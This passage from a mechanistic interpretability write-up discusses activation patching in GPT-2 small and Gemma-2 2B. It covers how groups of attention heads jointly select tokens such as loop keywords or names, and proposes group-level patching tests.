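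Makelov and colleagues think such cancellation is an unlikely explanation for their MLP result, partly because it would have to be almost exact. At least partial cancellation between attention heads is well documented, since suppressing heads work against name movers. The whole-layer patch in the test sequence would reveal this cancellation, because the single head's effect would exceed the layer's. In that case, the layer's effect would not be a strict upper bound on the head's.

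Wu and colleagues would still consider the effect of patching the first head a real fact about the network. Makelov and colleagues would presumably agree that the head can raise "continue", but would want more evidence before concluding that the model relies on it to choose the keyword. Noising the head in the clean run would help test this, although a backup head could hide the damage.

### Selection by a group of heads

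Wu and colleagues' experiments suggest that GPT-2 small spreads the choice of name over many heads. They tried to transfer the recipient's name through the outputs of heads in layer 9. Using only head 9.9, the strongest name mover, changed the answer as intended in 0% of cases. They needed up to 11 of the layer's 12 heads to get close to the layer's best score. Even that score was probably low, since they report only 13% for transferring the name through this type of activation.

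Head 9.9 can contribute to the answer and still score 0%. Suppose the right name trails by 3.5 logits and four heads can each add 1. Patching one, two or three of them leaves the wrong name ahead, and patching all four reverses the answer. Each head adds the same amount, so whichever is patched last will appear to select the name.

The same reasoning applies to the "break" heads in the keyword study. If the clean and corrupted runs favoured their own keywords equally strongly, a gap recovery of 25.4% would reduce the corrupted run's logit difference by about 51%. That is close to the 46.7% reduction that changed only 4.2% of answers in GPT-2 small. The five heads may therefore rarely change which keyword Gemma-2 2B writes, even though they account for about a quarter of the gap.

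Heads can also select a token together when none of them does so alone. In this invented example, head X raises both keywords and head Y lowers "break":

| Active heads | Logits: continue, break, other | P(continue) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33 |
| X only | 2, 2, 0 | 0.47 |
| Y only | 0, −2, 0 | 0.47 |
| X and Y | 2, 0, 0 | 0.79 |

On the strict view, neither head selects "continue", because X doesn't favour it over "break" and Y doesn't raise it. Together, they raise "continue" and leave the other logits unchanged. A researcher who tested the heads one at a time would classify X as "supports any loop keyword" and Y as "suppresses 'break'", and might conclude that the model has no mechanism for selecting "continue".

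In other cases, one group of heads determines which word is right and another produces it, as with the S-inhibition heads and name movers. Wessel found a similar division in Gemma-2 2B using a vector that represents the ABA rule, made by averaging each of 29 heads' outputs over many prompts and summing the averages. Adding a scaled-up version of this vector at layer 12 raised accuracy from 1% to 86% on prompts with no examples. When Wessel also disabled the nine retrieval heads, accuracy was only 13%. The vector determines which word is right, but the model needs the retrieval heads to produce it.

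The tests for the loop keywords should cover groups as well as single heads. Sen Sharma and colleagues found that patching one filter head was often too weak to change the answer, because the other filter heads and backup mechanisms could counteract the patch. A researcher could patch the whole group along the direct path, then leave out one head at a time to see which ones matter. If a group includes both steering heads and the heads they steer, the researcher would also need to measure the total effect, because the direct path leaves out the influence of one head on another.

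The size of the group also matters, because all the heads and MLPs together select the keyword by definition. The 79 filter heads are under 2% of the heads in their model, and five heads are 2.4% of those in Gemma-2 2B. Plotting the effect against the number of heads patched, alongside random groups of the same sizes, would show whether a few heads do most of the selecting or the effect keeps growing as more heads are patched.
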